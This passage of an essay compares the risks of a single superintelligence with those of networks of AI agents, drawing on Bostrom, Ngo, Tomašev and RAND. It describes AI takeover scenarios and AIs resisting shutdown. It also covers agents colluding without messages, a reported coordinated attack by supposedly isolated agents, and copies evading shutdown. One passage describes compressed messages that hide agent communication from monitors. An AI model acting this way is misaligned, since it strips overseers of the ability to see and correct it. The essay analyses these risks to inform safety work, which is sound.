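In the model, population size matters, but so does individual ability. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the population adds the same amount, about 0.7β. If better learners reduced α from 7 to 5, the population would gain as much as it would from growing more than sevenfold.

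*Limits to Learning* goes much further, claiming that humans and chimpanzees differ little or not at all in individual intelligence. That is hard to believe, since chimpanzees raised in human homes have never learned to speak or count as children do. The post itself says that evolution adapted human brains to absorb culture quickly. This exceptional talent for learning from others belongs to individual minds, and it made the collective brain possible. An AI with another such talent could be a quality superintelligence in Bostrom's sense and make much better use of culture.

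The post makes a better point when it offers readers a choice between an IQ of 200 and immediate access to all the research papers of the next fifty years. For most practical purposes, the papers would probably be more useful, because they would include the results of new experiments. But somebody has to write those papers, and the choice is less clear for an open question in mathematics.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make a similar argument about AI's future in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They think it is almost certainly wrong to picture superintelligence as a single giant mind. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social arrangements. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let people coordinate for longer than any of them lived. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand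 how they affected the whole economy, so the system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, and intelligence to grow "like a city".

The history is a good reason to take groups seriously, but a poor guide to what AI developers will do. Human brains have changed little since the first cities, so people could become more capable mainly by learning and organising better, whereas developers can also improve the minds themselves. Evans and colleagues also cite the conversational patterns inside reasoning models as evidence that reasoning is social, but a single mind questioning itself explains those patterns at least as well.

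Some of the disagreement is about words. Evans and colleagues imagine an agent that splits into copies when it meets a hard problem, gives each copy a subtask and recombines the results. They call this a society, but if the copies shared enough with each other, Bostrom could call the same system a single mind.

In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a friendly but sceptical reply, the network scientist Petter Holme points out that science seems to yield less and less for the effort it takes. He suggests that collective stupidity may now cancel out collective intelligence, in which case neither people nor AI agents could get much further. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against this, at least in mathematics. Holme also wants people to stop arguing from analogies with human society, since AI may soon develop in a very different direction.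 That warning applies equally to Bostrom's analogy with chimpanzees, Arbital's with companies and Evans's with cities.

Readers of *Superintelligence 5* argued about the same slowdown in science. One commenter estimated that the number of important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably grew by about the same factor, so the total number of advances hardly changed. The commenter blamed poor organisation, especially the failure to notice and spread good work. If that is right, one mind that could read and judge everything might achieve far more than today's scientists do together.

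Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A researcher who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said the first experiments on it were fairly simple, yet they earned a Nobel Prize. A few years later, a publishable experiment could require stacking perfectly clean sheets, attaching wires in exact positions and then destroying the material underneath. A better mind might design such an experiment more cleverly, but somebody would still have to carry it out, and a large group could run many experiments at once.

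## How would the catastrophic risks differ between one superintelligence and many?

A single superintelligence would be dangerous mainly if it had the wrong goals, because people might be unable to follow its plans or stop them. A collective could be dangerous even if each member did what its owner asked, because their interactions can cause harm. But having many AIs doesn't necessarily mean having many rival powers. Ten thousand copies working toward one goal could threaten people much as a single mind would, while several superintelligent minds with different goals might keep each other in check.

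### The threat from a single mind

Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could plausibly cause human extinction by default, without anyone designing it to. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of his argument, includes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's ability doesn't determine its goals. A brilliant AI could aim to prove as many theorems as possible and be indifferent to whether people survive. Bostrom added that very different goals call for some of the same means. An AI that proves theorems and an AI that makes paint would both do better with more electricity, and neither could finish its work if somebody switched it off. He also argued that a superintelligence would be mentally and physically able to take control of any resources on Earth, including people.

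Only part of this argument depends on how well the AI reasons. A mediocre AI can have the wrong goal, and can work out that being switched off would interfere with that goal. An AI would need much better reasoning to make plans that people can't follow and to get past every defence they set up.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harmless example of work that people can't follow. No mathematician understood it, but they knew within a day that it was correct because a program could check every step. No program can check whether a plan to redesign a country's power grid is safe, so engineers would have to either rely on the AI's own explanation or lose much of the benefit of its better reasoning by rejecting every plan they couldn't follow.

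Bostrom's scenario also requires a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but didn't try to use it to dominate the world. It's debatable whether it could have, since the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and industry to Germany. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that restrain people wouldn't restrain an AI.

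One of them is caution. Most people wouldn't bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. An AI whose goal made twice the resources exactly twice as valuable would be indifferent to that bet, and would accept it with a 51% chance of winning, because 0.51 × 2 is slightly more than 1. Developers might manage to train a superintelligence to be cautious, but intelligence alone wouldn't make it cautious.

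Whether the first such AI could defeat its rivals depends partly on timing. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two AIs that develop at the same speed, one of which starts earlier. The first AI ends up as the only power if

attack time < lag + defence time

The attack time is how long the first AI needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disempower an unprepared rival. The lag is how much later the second AI starts, and the defence time is how long it needs to prepare. If the attack takes 10 days, the lag is 30 days and the defence takes 3 days, the first AI wins, because the defence wouldn't be ready until day 33. If the lag is only 4 days, the defence is ready on day 7 and the second AI survives.

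Even a small lead could therefore be decisive. OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis only weeks before Alpöge and Claude's full proof, which suggests that the leading developers are close together. But a few weeks is a long lead if an attack takes days. In one illustration, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that the lead is probably months and that attacks and defences take days, and find at least a 92% probability that a single AI wins. The result depends on their assumptions, which in the simplest version are that the first AI attacks as soon as it can, the two AIs never bargain, and people don't detect or disable either of them.

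### Harm that no agent intends

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general intelligence may first appear in a network of weaker agents with different skills, which they call a "patchwork AGI". In their example of a financial report, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures and a third analyses them, while a coordinator hands out the work and writes the summary. None of the agents could produce the report alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow because the most powerful models cost too much to use for most tasks.

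Suppose the second agent in this example reads a loss as a profit, and trading agents at a dozen other firms buy shares because of the report. Other agents see the price rise and buy too. Each agent has done roughly what its owner asked, yet many people lose money when the mistake is discovered. It's hard to say who is responsible, which Tomašev and colleagues call a "problem of many hands". *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, a 2026 paper on economies of AI agents, makes the general point that aligning each agent does not guarantee that the group is aligned.

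Agents can also coordinate without exchanging messages. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing the market. If the owners of two petrol stations each told an agent to maximise profit, both agents could learn that any price cut leads the other to cut its price too. Customers would then pay as much as if the owners had secretly agreed to keep prices high.

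In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents meant to be isolated from one another had coordinated in a real attack. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), most of the agents on a shared message board took part. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence that those agents acted of their own volition, but adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. This doubt matters more for Bostrom's scenario, which requires an AI to pursue a goal of its own, than for the risks of a collective, which don't require that.

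A collective of AIs could threaten humanity if people came to depend on it for electricity, food and defence and could no longer switch it off safely. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo considers both one AI that seizes control through technological breakthroughs and several misaligned AIs that gradually gain influence until they are more powerful than people and any aligned AIs. The gradual version doesn't require any member to reason far better than the best humans. It could be enough for AIs to be cheaper and faster than people, so that companies and governments keep handing them more decisions.

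People might also fail to notice when a collective became dangerous. A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that there may be no clear moment when a patchwork AGI arrives. Its abilities could build up slowly, or jump when somebody introduces a better program for assigning tasks to existing agents. Tests of the individual models would not reveal that jump, because none of them would have changed. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects.

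Their expectation that general intelligence will appear first in a group is less convincing after the mathematical results of 2026. Some of those results came from large groups of agents, but the individual agents were very capable. The risks from agents interacting don't depend on whether general intelligence appears first in a group or in a single agent, since people will probably run many copies of any useful model.

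### Is a distributed superintelligence already here?

*Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* (2026), a paper from the American policy research organisation RAND, claims that a collective superintelligence already exists, spread across millions of models, agents and applications that together have abilities no single model has. The paper attributes much of their power to the advantages of machines rather than to unusual intelligence. Models are fast and cheap to run, have enormous memories, and are easy to copy and adapt.

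This doesn't meet Bostrom's definition, which requires the system to far surpass the scientific community, governments and the largest companies of the early twenty-first century. Having abilities that no single member has is a much lower standard. Even an amateur football team meets it, because no single player can attack and defend at the same time.

The millions of models also aren't one system in any strong sense. A chatbot in Lima and a coding agent in Oslo usually share no task and never exchange results. When researchers tested the two million agents on MoltBook, most requests to combine information got no reply. If RAND's paper also counts the people who use the models, the system is much more capable, but then most of its ability comes from human civilisation, which existed before language models. AI has since helped with some remarkable proofs, but nobody has shown a vast improvement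 across most fields.

The paper is more convincing about control. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own computers. If somebody discovers a dangerous fault, the developer can't recall the copies. This is a risk even if no copy is very intelligent, and rules that cover only a handful of leading laboratories won't remove it.

Restrictions can even make the spread worse. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) examines how users respond when a policy changes the cost of using AI through channels that society can and can't monitor. If a government required expensive identity checks for a monitored service, for example, some customers might switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors, and the policy would then have increased the use of AI that authorities can't see.

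### Are a thousand copies one actor or many?

Thousands of copies of one model usually act separately, but they can amount to a single actor if they share a goal. In a comment on Ngo's essay *AGIs as collectives*, Donald Hobson doubted that there is a sharp line between one AI and several. He listed degrees of similarity, ranging from exact duplicates, to copies with the same weights but different memories, to models with different designs.

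Hobson suggested two tests for whether a group of AIs counts as one or many. The first is whether two sets of computers would both still pursue goals if someone cut every cable between them. By this test, a thousand copies of a model are a thousand AIs, since each can work alone. The second is whether the AIs have different ultimate goals, which might give each a reason to outguess the others. By this test, the same thousand copies might be one AI.

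Copies of a model can have the same weights but different goals. If a seller tells one copy to get the highest price for a house and a buyer tells another to pay as little as possible, the two will bargain against each other. Copies could even conflict because they were identical. If each tried to keep itself running, they would compete for the same computers. But if every copy tried to bring about the same state of the world, such as one with more proved theorems, it wouldn't matter which copy succeeded, so they would have good reason to cooperate.

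Shared faults are harder to avoid, because giving copies different instructions and memories doesn't change their weights. Suppose a company has ten AI reviewers check a program for hidden malicious code, and each misses a certain trick 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten miss it once in 10 billion cases. If they are copies that overlook it for the same reason, all ten miss it 10% of the time. This can happen without the copies communicating or intending any harm. Tomašev and colleagues consider it an advantage that copies of one base model should have fewer conflicts within the group. That makes the group more effective but its members less useful as checks on each other.

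Correlation also weakens an argument for preferring several superintelligences to one, because the argument treats each AI's values as independent of the others'. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that every new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, the chance of a good outcome for humanity is 10%. If many AIs survive, about a tenth of them should be on humanity's side, and people might gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. They tentatively conclude that having many is safer, although people could die as bystanders if the AIs fought each other indefinitely.

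The argument assumes that each AI has a separate chance of being aligned. If that chance is 10%, the probability that at least one of 20 independent AIs is aligned is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If all 20 were copies of the same model with similar instructions, probably either all or none of them would be aligned, so the chance of having at least one aligned AI would be close to 10%. Models from different companies would fall somewhere in between, since they too tend to make the same mistakes. Even in the independent case, only two of the 20 superintelligences would be aligned on average, which might not be enough to protect anyone.

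### Does learning from human text make an AI humane?

Language models learn from human writing, so there is some reason to hope that they absorb human values as well as human knowledge. A model that predicts novels, court judgments and letters of apology well has to learn what people consider cruel or unfair. Developers can then ask for considerate behaviour in plain English, which would be useless with a system that had never learned what "considerate" means.

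But a model can know what people value without sharing those values, just as a good con artist knows what an honest person would say. The training text also includes threats, propaganda and the speeches of murderers in novels, and a model has to predict these as well. As Dearnaley argued, a language model can simulate many kinds of author, so a kind answer to one user doesn't show how it will behave in every situation.

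People also disagree about values. TypewriterLM was trained on texts written between 1700 and 1913, when many writers defended slavery or thought women shouldn't vote. A model that adopted the most common opinion in those texts could inherit that period's moral mistakes, just as a vote among astronomers in 1600 would have concluded that the planets move in circles. Modern text may also contain moral mistakes that people will recognise only later.

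According to the orthogonality thesis, ability alone doesn't guarantee good goals. This leaves open whether training on human text tends to produce them. However, the training methods most likely to produce superhuman reasoning depend less on human examples. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers, for instance, rewards a model for getting the right result, whether or not a decent person would have got it that way.

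A system built from human text may not stay understandable either. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a model trained mostly on human writing, but after reinforcement learning its reasoning was hard to read. Mathematicians can read Lean, the language of the Riemann proof, but still couldn't say how the proof worked. People might likewise read everything a superintelligence wrote and still not see what it was planning.

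### What safety work each form requires

Developers would have to do most of the safety work on an individual superintelligence before they gave it any power. They would need to train it to have acceptable goals, test whether it had them, and make sure it didn't behave well only during tests. One company would be responsible, and it would know which model to examine. But the examiners would be less intelligent than the system, and if it gained a decisive lead, they wouldn't be able to correct their mistakes.

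A collective requires the same work on each model, plus rules for how the models interact. Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, compares a group of AIs with a single AI that can do the same amount of high-level intellectual work. The group's members have to pass information to each other, perhaps in a shared language, so people might find it easier to see what the group is doing. Limiting how much the members can send could help further. Hobson replied that AIs under a tight limit would compress their messages, and well-compressed data looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decode it.

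A group of AIs would be harder to retrain than a single AI. Developers can train one AI directly on a new objective, but when a group succeeds or fails, they have to work out which members were responsible. Ngo cites research on a case where one agent starts to learn a useful skill but gets in the others' way at first, which lowers the group's reward, so training teaches it to stop trying. A group could also reorganise itself, for instance by changing who reports to whom, and a safety test of the old arrangement might not apply to the new one.

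Ngo expected a group of AIs to pursue goals less single-mindedly than a single AI, because its members might want different things. But competition among them could still push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour. He gave the example of chimpanzees, which are less safe because human companies compete, even though few companies are hostile to them. He thought the danger would depend mainly on how developers trained the individual AIs, and that with the same training it was unclear whether a single AI or a group would be preferable. One reader objected that most kinds of advanced AI are probably unsafe, so making one somewhat less goal-directed achieves little unless it leads to a safe design.

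Tomašev and colleagues are more optimistic about groups. They think a system of many agents may be easier to govern than one mind, because regulators can observe transactions between agents more easily than thoughts inside a network. They propose four layers of protection:

- Agents trade in a controlled market, separate from the open internet and critical infrastructure. Every agent has an identity tied to a legal owner, and automatic "circuit breakers" slow or stop activity if it becomes unstable.
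- Each agent must meet minimum standards before it enters the market, including resistance to manipulation and a reliable way to shut it down.
- Independent overseers watch for sudden jumps in ability and for tightly connected groups of agents that accumulate resources.
- Laws assign liability, require insurance and prevent any one group from gaining too much power.

For liability, they point to company law, which can hold a firm responsible for harm without first deciding which employee caused it. This works only if authorities can identify the firm. On MoltBook, observers couldn't always tell which accounts were AI agents, because some were people pretending to be agents, according to *AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026).

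Shutting down a collective also requires finding every part of it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) warned that copies an AI has started on other machines may keep running after somebody shuts down the original. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to track every subtask an agent passes on. That is feasible in a market where every agent is registered, but much less so among the downloaded models that RAND's paper describes, which nobody has to register. Safety checks also take time and computing power, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones unless customers will pay more for certified safety.

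Macmillan-Scott, Gavenčiak and colleagues argue for restricting agents' abilities and resources and combining the agents in ways that people can follow, as a complement to building stronger individual agents. This could work well for problems that many modest steps can solve. It would be less useful for a problem that requires an insight that no agent in the group could reach, and a developer who wanted that insight would be tempted to raise the limits.

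Evans and colleagues also want safety research to pay more attention to institutions and oversight, and less to the capacity of individual models. But institutions control people partly because no single person is vastly more capable than everyone who enforces the rules. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable system might manipulate human checkers or overwhelm them with more decisions than they can review. If one member of a collective became superintelligent itself, rules designed for ordinary agents might not constrain it, so governing the group doesn't remove the need to align each model.
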